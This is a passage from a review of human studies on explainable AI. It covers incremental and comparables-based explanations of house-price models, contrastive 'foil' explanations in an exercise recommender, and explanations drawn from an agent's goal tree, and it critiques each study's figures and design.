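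### What 160 participants did

For the main experiment, Bo and colleagues recruited people through the online platform Prolific. They taught participants to read the tables, then tested whether they could, for example, read off a factor, find a contribution and decide which group a house belonged to. Of the 496 people who took this screening test, 160 passed and continued. Those who finished took a median of 96 minutes and earned £9 plus a bonus for accurate estimates and recall.

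Each participant saw only one of the four explanation types. Otherwise, someone who had learned one set of factors might have carried it over to the next. The researchers chose 100 houses, half of them large, and each participant saw a random 30. Each of the 30 trials had three pages:

1. The first page showed the house's attribute values but hid the factors and contributions. The participant estimated both the explanation's price and the AI's price. They could type in factors of their own, and the program would do the arithmetic.
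2. The second page added the factors, the contributions and the explanation's price. The participant estimated the AI's price again.
3. The third page revealed the AI's actual price, so that the participant could learn from any mistake.

The first five trials also included questions that prompted participants to think about which attributes mattered most and in which direction. After the last trial, participants tried to recall the factors for houses in general, typical houses and large houses, and then rated the explanations.

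Participants who learned from global or incremental explanations took 46.8 seconds on average to make their estimates. Those who learned from separate or local explanations took 55.7 seconds, or 1.19 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). One figure caption in the paper implies that participants could see the explanation during the timed task, but the definition of the measure and the statistical analysis both specify the task without it. The times therefore apply to the first page, where the factors were hidden, and measure how quickly people made an estimate from what they had learned.

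This result does not contradict the student who found the extra sums slow, because that student was adding up the numbers in an explanation, while participants in the timed task could let the program calculate. Speed also helps only if the estimates are accurate. Global explanations were as fast to use as incremental ones, but people who learned from global explanations made much larger errors.

### Accuracy, recall and ratings

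Bo and colleagues mostly compared groups of explanation types, so the average errors below combine two or three types.

| Task | More accurate types | Less accurate types | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the explanation's price, factors hidden | Separate and incremental: $134,200 | Global and local: $231,600 | 42% |
| Estimate the AI's price, factors hidden | Separate, incremental and local: $172,600 | Global: $270,100 | 36% |
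| Estimate the AI's price, explanation visible | Separate, incremental and local: $66,000 | Global: $145,100 | 55% |

The paper gives smaller percentages for these results than the last column above. For the first task, it reports "16.5% lower error", which is the $97,500 difference divided by the average house price of $589,800. The last column divides the difference by the larger error, which is how most readers would understand "lower error". The paper's summary table reverses the order of the explanation types for the first task, but its text and average errors both show that separate and incremental explanations did better.

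The second task is the strongest test of what people learned about the AI, since they had to predict the AI's estimate of a house's price from the attributes alone. Incremental explanations did better than global ones and about as well as separate ones. Even so, the average error was $172,600, or 29% of the average price, so participants had only a rough idea of how the AI would price a house.

The third task is a weaker test of understanding because the explanation's price was on the screen. The faithfulness tests suggest that, on an even mix of typical and large houses, someone who copied that price would miss the AI's price by about $65,000 with incremental explanations and about $81,000 with global ones. People who saw global explanations would therefore probably have done better to copy the price than to make their own estimates.

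Increments are meant partly to help with unusual cases, so the results for large houses matter most, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper says that, with the factors hidden, people who learned from separate or incremental explanations had errors $104,600 smaller than those who learned from local ones. It then gives average errors of $104,600 for the first group and $292,800 for the comparison group, which it labels as global and local combined. Those averages differ by $188,200. If $104,600 is the correct difference, the first group's average would be $188,200, and someone may have copied the wrong number into the text. The paper consistently reports that separate and incremental explanations helped more with large houses, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

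The recall results are narrower than the phrase "memorable understanding" in the paper's title might suggest. For most factors, recall did not differ significantly between the explanation types. The notable exception was the fixed amount, where forgetting the increment would make an estimate for a large house wrong by $371,000. People who had seen incremental explanations recalled the fixed amount more accurately than those who had seen global or local ones, by an average of $456,000 (± $185,000). They also recalled it slightly, but not significantly, better than people who had seen separate explanations.

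The comparison with local explanations tests more than memory. Participants in the local group had seen a different fixed amount for each house and never a general one, so they had to infer an answer. Those in the global group had seen only one set of factors, but they also had to answer questions about typical and large houses separately.

Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the explanation types. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the explanations 0.84 for helpfulness. They rated the ease of estimating prices without an explanation at −0.75, which means they found it somewhat difficult.

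Incremental explanations were significantly better than separate ones only on speed. Bo and colleagues had also expected them to be more memorable, and the small difference in recall was in their favor. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two types are equally good, because the study averaged only 40 people per type and could easily have missed a modest advantage.

### Houses, novices and a single session

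The results come from people who could already read the tables. About two thirds of people failed the screening test, so many ordinary users might need more help to use any of these explanations. The test also differed between explanation types, because each had its own layout and rules. If more people failed the test for a more complicated layout, those who passed may have been better with numbers, which would make that type of explanation look more effective.

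Bo and colleagues tested only the house price application on people. The heart disease and fuel economy results show how closely the formulas imitate the AI, but nobody had to learn those formulas. Bo and colleagues suspect that incremental explanations could still be overwhelming in less familiar areas such as medical diagnosis, or where the factors are awkward decimals. They also expect experts to benefit less, because experts can handle complex data and have their own conventions. Participants only had to predict the AI's output, not decide whether to buy a house or whether to trust the AI's price.

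The test was also small for a method meant for complicated models, with only four attributes and one split. Each further split would add another column of increments, and real models may use a hundred attributes. Bo and colleagues suggest starting with a very short base explanation and gradually adding attributes for special cases, but they note that learning about a new attribute is harder than adjusting a familiar factor. The method could also use curves instead of straight lines, with a base curve for each attribute and a second curve for the change, though they did not test this on people either.

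The recall test came at the end of the same session, after 30 houses and repeated feedback, so it measured what people could reproduce after about an hour and a half of practice but not whether they would remember it the next day. Bo and colleagues think more time might also help people learn separate explanations, though perhaps less than it would help them learn incremental ones.

### From groups of houses to other changes

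The same research group has since developed the idea in two directions. Zhang and colleagues adjust a known example instead of a base set of factors. Wang and colleagues keep the base factors but use them to explain a second, related AI system. For example, a person who knows how one system predicts diabetes can learn how another predicts heart disease by changing only some of the factors.

Wang and colleagues treat the incremental explanation as a special case of a more general formula. If *w* is the list of original factors and *w′* the list of new ones, then

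*w′* = *Aw* + *c*

where *A* is a table of multipliers and *c* is a list of amounts to add. If *A* leaves every factor as it is and *c* contains the increments, the result is the incremental explanation. To move from one disease to another, *A* multiplies each factor by its own number and *c* is zero. In one of their examples, body mass index has a similar effect on both predictions, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes, and average blood sugar has a weaker effect in the opposite direction. When two systems use different attributes, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other, *A* combines several old factors into each new one. A penalty again favours the simplest change, which for multipliers means keeping most of them at one.

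They also removed the fixed amount, because they considered it confusing for people without technical training. Their explanations start from the average prediction and count each attribute from its average value:

average prediction + Σ*w*(*x* − average *x*)

This gives the same total, but the starting number is now the prediction for an average case, which a reader can interpret. The one notable recall advantage of incremental explanations was for the number that this change eliminates. Counting living area from a realistic size would also shrink the change in the fixed amount for large houses, as in the earlier example.

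Wang and colleagues ran one experiment with 400 participants on related predictions and another with 222 on different attributes, both using health and air pollution data. In the first, people who saw how the factors changed generally made the most accurate estimates for the second system and best understood how the two systems were related. The benefit was less consistent in the second experiment. On the health data, people who saw the changes were not significantly better at making estimates for the second system or recalling its factors than people who saw a standalone explanation of it. In smaller studies with students, some preferred the standalone explanation because it was simpler, and two did not understand the table that linked the different attributes.

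Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with typical and large houses in either experiment, because they thought Bo and colleagues had already covered that case. They expect people to find additions easier than multiplications, which would favour the original incremental explanation, but they did not compare the two.

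## Adjusting a known example step by step to reach a new case

A base set of factors doesn't describe any particular house, so people have to learn it before it can help them. A recent sale on the next street is more concrete, because somebody paid that price for that house. Zhang and colleagues' Comparables XAI starts from such a sale, adjusts the sold house step by step to match the new one, and shows how each step affects the price.

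### How appraisers adjust a sale

Property appraisers call the house they are valuing the subject, and a similar house that has already sold a comparable. *The Sales Comparison Approach* (2026), an Indiana training course from the Department of Local Government Finance, gives the subject's value as the comparable's sale price plus or minus adjustments. Appraisers always adjust the comparable, because its price is the one they know. If the comparable has three bathrooms and the subject has two, they subtract the value of a bathroom. If only the subject has a garage, they add the value of a garage.

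The table summarizes an example from the *Residential Sales Comparison Grid (Model)* (2024), which the Grayson Central Appraisal District in Texas publishes for homeowners who want to dispute a valuation.

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 | Comparable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $360,000 | $400,000 | $389,350 |
| Land | −$394 | +$384 | −$1,641 |
| Build quality | $0 | −$17,002 | $0 |
| Condition | −$3,154 | −$10,685 | +$3,440 |
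| Living area, garage, porches and outbuildings | −$11,636 | −$30,609 | −$51,350 |
| Adjusted price | $344,816 | $342,088 | $339,799 |

The starting prices differ by up to $40,000, but the adjusted prices differ by at most about $5,000. This agreement is reassuring, because correct adjustments should bring every comparable to roughly the same value. The average adjusted price, $342,234, is the estimate for the subject.

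The adjustments need their own evidence. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, sets rules for the appraisals behind those loans. Its *Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) bars appraisers from applying a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot when market analysis supports $100. Appraisers must also explain which sales they gave the most weight, and the final value must lie between the lowest and highest adjusted prices.

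Even a well-researched rate may not be right for every house. One question in the Indiana course is whether a second bathroom adds as much value as the first. If it adds less, the right adjustment depends on how many bathrooms the comparable already has, so a single factor per bathroom will be wrong for some houses.

### Four ways to explain with known houses

Zhang and colleagues compared four explanations. Each shows the new house beside one or more comparables, with the comparables' real prices and the AI's predictions for all the houses.

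The simplest explanation leaves the comparables unadjusted and averages their prices, giving more weight to houses that are more similar to the new one. If *y* is a comparable's price and *ρ* is its similarity to the new house, the estimate is Σ*ρy* / Σ*ρ*. The weights don't reflect the direction of the differences, so if every comparable is larger than the new house, the average will probably be too high.

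Another explanation fits a linear regression to the comparables and applies its factors to the new house. The house data have six attributes, so the regression has six factors and a fixed amount. Participants in the main experiment never saw more than four comparables, which is too few to determine the factors because many different sets would fit four prices exactly.

Linear adjustments are closer to what the appraiser does. LIME fits a local surrogate model for each comparable, and the model's factors supply the adjustments. Like other local factors, these become less reliable the more the new house differs from the comparable.

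Trace adjustments replace the single straight line with a chain of shorter lines that follow the AI's predictions from the comparable house to the new one. With either kind of adjustment, the program then averages the adjusted prices, weighted by similarity.

Case-based reasoning, a long-established branch of AI, also adapts old answers to new problems. *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features* (2021) describes systems in which a neural network learns to predict the difference between two solutions from the difference between two problems. Those systems adapt an old case to find an answer, whereas Comparables XAI does so to explain an answer that a model has already produced.

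### A path made of straight pieces

Suppose an AI's predicted house price rises by $200 per square foot up to 2,000 square feet and by $50 per square foot beyond that. The comparable has 1,500 square feet and the new house has 2,500. A linear adjustment at the comparable's rate adds 1,000 × $200, or $200,000, but the AI's predictions for the two houses differ by only $125,000. A trace that passes through a hypothetical house of 2,000 square feet gives the correct difference, because it adds $100,000 in the first step and $25,000 in the second.

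In general, a trace runs through a series of points *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>T</sub>, each of which is a full list of attribute values. The first point is the comparable, the last is the new house, and those between are hypothetical houses. On step *t* the trace has its own factors *w*<sub>t</sub> and fixed amount *b*<sub>t</sub>, and the price at a point *p* is *w*<sub>t</sub>·*p* + *b*<sub>t</sub>, where the dot means multiplying each value by its factor and adding the results. Neighbouring formulas have to give the same price where they meet, so each fixed amount follows from the one before:

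*b*<sub>t+1</sub> = *b*<sub>t</sub> + (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>t+1</sub>)·*p*<sub>t</sub>

The price therefore cannot jump between steps, as it did at the size threshold in the incremental explanation. Over step *t* it changes by

*w*<sub>t</sub>·(*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t−1</sub>)

If only one attribute changes in a step, this is that attribute's factor times its difference, the same calculation as for House A and House B.

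The program starts with small random numbers and repeatedly revises both the factors and the intermediate points to bring the trace closer to the AI's predictions. It needs only those predictions, so it works with any kind of predictive model.

*Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest* (Harvey, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also follows a path between two real cases, such as a refused loan applicant and a similar one with a better prediction. It draws a straight line between them and counts how many of the model's decision thresholds the line crosses for each attribute. The count shows which differences matter to the model, but it is not an amount of money, so a reader could not add it to a known price.

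### Five aims for the steps

Many paths lead from one house to another, some easier to follow than others. The program chooses among them by minimizing a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Aim | What it asks for | What the program penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The trace matches the AI's predictions | The gap between the two | 1 |
| Sparsity | Few attributes change between neighbouring points | The sum of all changes in attribute values along the path | 10 |
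| Disjointness | Each attribute changes only once | The number of changes in the attribute that changes most often | 10 |
| Monotonicity | Attributes and price keep moving in one direction | Each reversal, by the product of the two opposing changes | 1 |
| Evenness | Every step changes the price by a similar amount | Squared differences from the average step | 1 |

Some of these aims conflict. Going from House B to House A, the extra space adds $38,000 and the lower grade subtracts $30,000. Changing one attribute at a time makes the price rise and then fall, which violates monotonicity. Changing both together avoids the reversal but makes the reader follow two changes in one step.

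Disjointness can also hide the changes in rate that a trace is supposed to reveal. In the example with two rates, living area changes twice, first to 2,000 square feet and then to 2,500. If it could change only once, the trace could still reach the right total with a single rate of $125 per square foot, but readers would not see that space becomes less valuable in larger houses.

The sparsity penalty does not quite match its purpose. If living area changes by 0.27 thousand square feet and condition by one point, the changes sum to 1.27 whether they happen together or separately. The penalty therefore discourages moving an attribute back and forth, but not changing many attributes in one step. Disjointness does not prevent such steps either, since a single step that changed every attribute would change each only once. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on either sparsity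 or disjointness in tests with house prices, the traces needed fewer adjustments.

Increasing the weight on any of the other four aims made the traces less faithful. The researchers stopped at 10 for both sparsity and disjointness, because higher sparsity weights removed few further adjustments and higher disjointness weights sharply reduced faithfulness. They kept the monotonicity weight low because it had little practical effect on the number of reversals.

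Monotonicity matters more when someone has to carry out the steps. *Simple Steps to Success* (Hamer, Perello and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that suggests changes to a refused applicant. The applicant makes some of them and returns for new suggestions until the system approves the application. Applicants would waste effort if they were told to save more at one step and less at the next. A reader of a price explanation only has to follow the reasoning, and can accept a price that goes down and then up.

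### A 910-square-foot house

In the study's main example, the new house has 910 square feet and is 2.34 miles from downtown. The first comparable sold for $600,000 and has the same grade, age and number of bathrooms as the new house, so only three attributes need to change.

| Step | Change | Effect | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 sq ft | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
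| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| 3 | Distance from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

Rounding accounts for the missing $100 in step 2. A second comparable sold for $710,000. Its adjustments are +$3,100 for half a bathroom more, −$98,700 for less space and +$47,900 for a shorter distance, which bring it to $662,300. The program gives the two houses weights of 46% and 54%, so the final estimate is

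0.46 × $570,700 + 0.54 × $662,300 = $620,200

The arithmetic is correct, but the steps do not follow the AI very closely. A careful reader can check this because the interface also shows the AI's predictions.

| | Comparable 1 | Comparable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's prediction for the comparable | $554,400 | $630,000 |
| AI's prediction for the new house | $504,600 | $504,600 |
| Difference according to the AI | −$49,800 | −$125,400 |
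| Sum of the adjustments | −$29,300 | −$47,700 |
| Discrepancy | $20,500 | $77,700 |

For the second house, the adjustments account for well under half of the difference they are meant to explain. On two other screens from the study, the adjustments exceed the difference. They lower the price by $20,900 on one screen, where the AI's predictions differ by $3,600, and by $155,400 on the other, where the predictions differ by $120,000.

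Even a perfectly faithful trace would not end at the AI's prediction, because it starts from a real sale price. With *y* for the comparable's price, *f* for the AI model, *c* for the comparable and *s* for the new house, it would end at

*y* + *f*(*s*) − *f*(*c*) = *f*(*s*) + [*y* − *f*(*c*)]

A faithful trace would end at the AI's prediction for the new house plus the amount by which the AI underestimated the comparable. The AI was $45,600 too low on the first comparable and $80,000 too low on the second, so the faithful traces would end at $550,200 and $584,600, with a weighted average of $568,800. The explanation's estimate of $620,200 is $115,600 above the AI's prediction. About $64,200 of that corrects for the AI's errors on the comparables, which may well improve the estimate. The other $51,400 comes from unfaithful steps.

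The distance step also looks suspicious. Moving the first house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds $44,800, a rate of nearly $900,000 per mile. For the second house, the rate is about $435,000 per mile. Either the AI's predictions change abruptly around that distance or the trace misrepresents them. A standalone list might not have revealed the problem, because it would not have shown the small difference in distance next to the large change in price. The amount assigned to each step may also depend on the order of the steps, as it does whenever a model does more than add up separate contributions, and the trace shows only one order.

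### Accuracy on five kinds of data

Zhang and colleagues first tested the explanations without people, using data on house prices in King County, software developers' salaries, the energy use of buildings, the response of cancer cells to drugs, and crop yields in India. Their house price model was off by $107,800 on average. They varied the number of comparables from one to eight and how much the comparables differed from the new case. For each explanation, they measured how far its estimate was from the true value and from the AI's prediction, and the range between the lowest and highest comparable after any adjustment.

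On house prices, traces did best on all three measures and linear adjustments came second. Linear regression did about as badly as unadjusted examples. The other datasets showed similar trends. Using more comparables or closer ones generally made the estimates more accurate, although distance hardly affected accuracy in the drug data.

Traces also produced the narrowest ranges, but a narrow range is weaker evidence than it looks. If every trace were perfectly faithful, all the adjusted prices would include the same prediction for the new house and would differ only by the AI's errors on the comparables. If that prediction were far off, the adjusted prices could therefore agree closely and all be wrong. Agreement between an appraiser's adjusted sales is better evidence when the rates come from the market, because it does not depend on one model's prediction for the new house.

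### How students used the explanations

The researchers then watched 25 university students estimate real house prices, salaries and energy use while thinking aloud. The students studied many different subjects, and two of them studied real estate. Each student tried two or three kinds of explanation in an hour-long session.

With unadjusted examples, students often relied on the one or two most similar houses and ignored the rest. Some also studied the AI's mistakes. If the AI had priced every example house too low, they raised their own estimate above its prediction for the new house. This correction was harder when the AI had priced some houses too high and others too low.

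Linear regression appealed mainly to students with a technical or business background. Others found its factors abstract and preferred the weighted average. One objected that the regression gave too much weight to education for a person who had worked for 25 years. Such odd factors are unsurprising when the regression has so few examples to fit.

The real estate students found linear adjustments familiar, and one described the task as very similar to her daily work. Students without that background also trusted the adjusted prices more than the original ones. One checked only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then followed the program's estimate. Another wanted to know where the adjustments came from, which the linear version does not show.

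Those who opened the traces got an answer to that question. One student liked having less to look at in each step, and another gained confidence because the adjusted prices were close together. But three students called the display overwhelming. Most kept the steps collapsed and were content to know they were available. One was convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt "lazy looking at the expanded table anymore", especially with three or four comparables.

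That behaviour saves time, but people can then trust a trace they no longer read. Someone who skipped the steps for the 910-square-foot house would have missed the implausible effect of moving it 80 metres.

### An experiment with 330 people

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people through Prolific. Each person saw one kind of explanation and estimated either house prices or salaries. The researchers dropped energy use after a pilot study because participants had trouble picturing it clearly. The number of comparables varied from one to four across each participant's cases. Participants completed four practice cases with feedback, then test cases without it, and took a median of 52 minutes.

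Instead of a single estimate, participants gave a low and a high figure that they were 90% confident would contain the actual value. The researchers calculated three measures from these answers:

- the distance from the middle of the range to the actual value,
- the width of the range,
- the likelihood of the actual value if the range represents a bell curve, which is highest when the range is both narrow and close to the truth.

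People who saw traces did better on all three measures than people who saw the other explanations. Their errors were smaller (*p* < 0.0001) and their ranges narrower (*p* = 0.0008). The analysis used logarithms and put houses and salaries on a common scale, so these results do not convert directly into dollars saved.

The researchers had expected people to do better with linear adjustments than with unadjusted examples, but they did not, even though linear adjustments had produced more accurate estimates in the tests without people. So adjusting a known example, which professionals find natural, may be of little help to others when the adjustments come from a rough surrogate.

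Two comparables led to smaller errors and narrower ranges than one. Adding a third did not significantly improve either at the study's strict threshold of 0.005, and errors increased from three to four. Two or three examples were therefore enough for this task. Appraisers usually need more, since Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025) requires at least three completed sales and the Indiana course recommends three to five. Appraisers need enough sales to give a lender or tax office evidence of the market, while the experiment measured how many examples a newcomer could use at once.

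Participants rated all the explanations as helpful and fairly easy to use, with little difference between them. The paper's summary table lists traces as more helpful, but its text reports no significant difference. Participants tended to rate the detailed steps lower than the other parts of the display, but not significantly. An explanation can therefore help people make better estimates even if they don't like it more than the others.

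The width of people's ranges may not show how sure they were. Participants earned £0.10 for each range that contained the actual value and stayed within about 10% of it, so even unsure participants had a reason to give a narrow one. The median bonus was £0.60, or six successful answers. The width was also much more closely related to the spread of the comparables' prices on the screen than to the type of explanation. None of the three measures gives the share of ranges that contained the actual value, which would show whether people had become better informed or only more confident. The smaller errors suggest that they were at least partly better informed.

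It is also unclear what the steps contributed. The trace group saw both a more accurate estimate and the steps behind it, and no group saw the same estimate without the steps. Participants may have just followed a better number, as one of the students did with linear adjustments. The disappointing result for linear adjustments suggests that a somewhat better number is not always enough, but measuring the effect of the steps would require a group that sees only the estimate.

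Participants estimated what a house had sold for or what a person earned, not what the AI would predict, and they could see the AI's prediction the whole time. The experiment therefore measures the quality of their decisions more than their understanding of the AI. For example, a participant who notices that the AI has underpriced every comparable house, and so estimates a higher price than the AI, does well in this task. The same answer would count as an error in a forward simulation, where participants have to predict the AI's output.

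### Hypothetical houses and professional appraisers

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real estate professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. All were willing to try AI tools, but one would not trust an AI prediction without an explanation. Another thought comparables with adjustments were the ideal form of explanation because they matched existing practice and would be quick to verify. Professionals' own adjustments are not always transparent either. One interviewee said appraisers at their firm apply the rules without deriving them.

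The researchers showed the professionals several versions of the traces, including four that each left out one of the aims for readability. The professionals liked small steps that changed one attribute at a time, though one would accept several changes to the same attribute if they showed that its effect was nonlinear. They did not need the price to keep moving in one direction, because real adjustments often include both increases and decreases. Very large adjustments made them doubt whether the comparable was similar enough. Forcing the steps to be even could hide this warning sign by splitting one large adjustment into several modest ones.

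The professionals disagreed about the hypothetical houses used as steps between the comparable and the new house. One, who often struggled to find enough comparables, welcomed them as extra reference points. Another objected that they "lack real market prices and aren't reliable", and that basing each step on the last could add uncertainty.

The objection is sound if the purpose is to value a house. No buyer ever paid $523,200 for the first hypothetical house, and its price contains no information about the market beyond the original sale and whatever the AI learned from its training data. Using it as another comparable would treat the AI's prediction as evidence for itself. Fannie Mae forbids a milder version of this, in which an appraiser creates a comparable by adding the price of an empty plot to the price of a house without land. If the purpose is to explain the AI, a hypothetical house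 is legitimate because the AI does make a prediction for it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interface should clearly label such houses as hypothetical.

Some hypothetical cases may also be unrealistic, like the studio with five bathrooms. In one of the drug examples, the first step turns a stomach cancer cell line into a soft tissue one but leaves its growth pattern and the medium it grows in unchanged. None of the five aims penalizes unrealistic cases.

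### Finding the comparables

Comparables XAI takes the comparables as given, although several of the professionals' difficulties began with finding them. If the comparables are poorly chosen, the trace must cover a long distance, and accuracy on house prices fell as that distance grew. Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* that a program can value property significantly better if it learns which past sales to select instead of following a fixed rule. But the sales that give the most accurate price may not be the ones a homeowner recognizes or finds easy to compare.

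The method also needs a quantity to adjust. Zhang and colleagues suggest it could explain classifications by adjusting a probability, such as a patient's risk of disease, instead of a price. They recommend it for decisions that require carefully comparing many attributes, not for everyday public use, because some of the less technical students found the spreadsheet's calculations unfamiliar.

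## Explaining why one option was chosen rather than another

If an AI system scores its options, the explainer can subtract an alternative's scores from those of the recommended option and report the considerations on which the two differ. This method compares options rather than cases because a choice between two treatments, for example, concerns a single patient.

The explainer also has to pick the alternative, or foil. A system usually rejects many options, and most readers will have thought of only one or two of them. Buçinca and colleagues tested two ways to choose the foil, predicting the reader's alternative and asking the reader for it, against picking one at random.

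### Pilates or resistance training

Their system recommends exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training for her. It produces the explanation in four steps:

1. A task model scores each exercise for Natalie and recommends the best one. This is the fact.
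2. A model of human choices scores the same exercises as an average layperson would, and picks the likeliest choice other than the recommendation. This is the foil.
3. A contrast module finds the considerations on which the two exercises differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the result into a short paragraph.

Both models score exercise *y* for person *x* with the same linear formula, Σ*w* *g*(*x*, *y*), where *g* measures how well the exercise matches the person on each consideration. Only the factors *w* differ. A kinesiologist, an expert on human movement, ranked exercises for a series of fictional people, and a program searched for the factors that best reproduced the rankings. The program found the human model's factors in the same way, from the choices of people recruited online.

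The contrast module then calculates, for each consideration,

*w*<sub>e</sub> *g*(*x*, fact) − *w*<sub>e</sub> *g*(*x*, foil)

where *w*<sub>e</sub> is the expert's factor. This is the calculation used for House A and House B, with points instead of dollars. The points below are invented, and a negative score means that the exercise falls short of what Natalie wants.

| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
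|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building muscle | −1 | +3 | −4 |
| Flexibility | +4 | −4 | +8 |
| Indoors | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| In a group | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | +4 |

The standalone explanation in the study covers intensity, both goals and both preferences. The contrastive one includes the concession that resistance training may build more muscle, and gives a single reason for choosing pilates, that it does more for flexibility.

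The language model receives the considerations that favour each exercise, but not the sizes of the differences. A reader therefore learns that flexibility favours pilates and muscle favours resistance training, but not that flexibility counts for twice as much in this comparison.

The subtraction also uses only the expert's factors, because the human model serves only to pick the foil. If laypeople choose resistance training because they give too much weight to muscle, their mistake lies in the difference between their factors and the expert's, which the contrast module never calculates. The explanation addresses the wrong answer people tend to give, but doesn't tell them why they tend to give it.

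The language model has to add some facts that the contrast module doesn't supply. If someone wants to lose weight, the module may output only that running is better than pilates for cardiovascular fitness. The language model adds that cardiovascular exercise helps with weight loss. One researcher read every explanation in the experiment and found that the model sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. Nobody could check every explanation by hand in a system with many users.

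### What 628 people learned

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 628. Each participant chose among seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Participants completed five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The last five measured learning, since participants could no longer see a recommendation. The researchers adjusted the final scores for how well each person had done at the start.

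| Condition | Help during the 14 tasks | Final score | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | Recommendation contrasted with the likely human choice | 0.47 | 58% |
| Own choice as foil | Participant answers first, then sees a contrast with that answer | 0.43 | 59% |
| Random foil | Recommendation contrasted with any other exercise | 0.41 | 54% |
| Standalone | Recommendation with all the reasons for it | 0.39 | 58% |
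| No AI | None | 0.32 | |

Only the predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the standalone explanation. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or 0.4 of a correct answer per person on a five-question test. All three kinds of contrast led to significantly more learning than having no AI. The standalone explanation's advantage over no AI was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

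The comparison with the no-AI group favours the groups that had AI support. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20% during the 14 tasks, but only from the groups with AI support, so some of the weakest participants may have remained in the group without it. This exclusion does not affect the comparison between the predicted foil and the standalone explanation, because the same rule applied to both.

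People who supplied their own foil did not learn significantly more than those who saw a standalone explanation, or significantly less than those who saw a predicted foil. This is surprising because a person's own choice should be the best foil, as the system doesn't have to guess it. One possible reason is that when a participant's answer matched the recommendation, there was nothing to contrast, so the system showed a standalone explanation instead. This condition therefore mixed contrastive and standalone explanations.

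Participants who were asked to answer first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted foil. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this because a system that criticizes every answer can seem like a micromanager. Predicting the foil avoided this problem with no measurable loss of learning.

The evidence that a predicted foil is better than a random one is weaker. The difference between 0.47 and 0.41 was not significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.09). The researchers note that any of the seven exercises would suit at least some of a person's needs, so even a random foil was worth considering. A randomly chosen medical treatment, however, could be useless or dangerous, so comparing the recommendation with it would waste a doctor's time. The researchers also think that modeling each person's choices separately could work better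 than their single model of the average person, because the people who supplied the training data often disagreed.

Participants who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, benefited more than those who scored low. With a predicted foil, high scorers averaged 0.52 on the final test and low scorers averaged 0.42. How much participants enjoyed demanding mental work made no significant difference.

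### Accuracy, wrong advice and effort

Contrastive explanations did not improve people's decisions while they had AI help. Their accuracy was 0.56 with a predicted foil, 0.57 with their own choice as the foil and 0.58 with a standalone explanation, compared with about 0.3 without AI. The simulated AI was right in 10 of the 14 tasks, so a person who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.71.

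Contrast also did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it more than half the time under every kind of explanation, and their accuracy fell to 0.14, about half that of people working alone. The design made these errors hard to detect. The AI's wrong recommendation was the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, and the predicted foil was their next most likely mistake, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. The experiment does not show whether people would reject bad advice if the foil were the correct answer.

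More worryingly, people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation accepted wrong advice as often as everyone else. In earlier studies, people who answered first were less likely to accept it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, which cancels the benefit of deciding first. If they are right, a well-chosen foil makes a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

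Participants rated mental demand with a single question, and the five groups did not differ significantly. This does not support the idea that contrastive explanations take less effort, although one question is a crude measure. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a small study of people supervising a collision-avoidance system for ships. They liked the contrastive explanations but reported a higher workload, probably because they had more information to process. One participant thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty, according to the paper.

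Participants in the exercise study were also poor judges of what they had learned. Their learning did not correlate with how competent they felt or how demanding they found the task, and it had a very weak negative correlation with enjoyment.

The exercise study took place in one session, so it does not show whether the learning lasted. The task also suited the method, because a fact about pilates applies to many people. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, where a reason for choosing one candidate may not help with the next. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a model of one expert's rankings, so participants were learning that expert's priorities.

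### How a contrast removes an agent's reasons

Unlike an exercise recommender, which makes one choice at a time, a robot or software agent makes a series of choices to reach a goal. Winikoff represents the agent's options as a tree. An agent getting coffee, for example, first chooses among the kitchen, a colleague's office and a shop. If it chooses the kitchen, it needs its own staff card or a borrowed one.

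The full explanation of why an agent took its own card includes every goal, condition and preference on the path to that action. If the question is why it did not take a colleague's card instead, the explanation leaves out everything that applies equally to both cards.

| Reason in the full explanation | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It has its own card | Yes | Taking the card requires it |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This preference decided between the cards |
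| It wants kitchen coffee | No | Either card serves this goal |
| A staff card is available | No | This condition applies to kitchen coffee with either card |
| The colleague with the coffee machine is out | No | This concerns the earlier choice of where to go |
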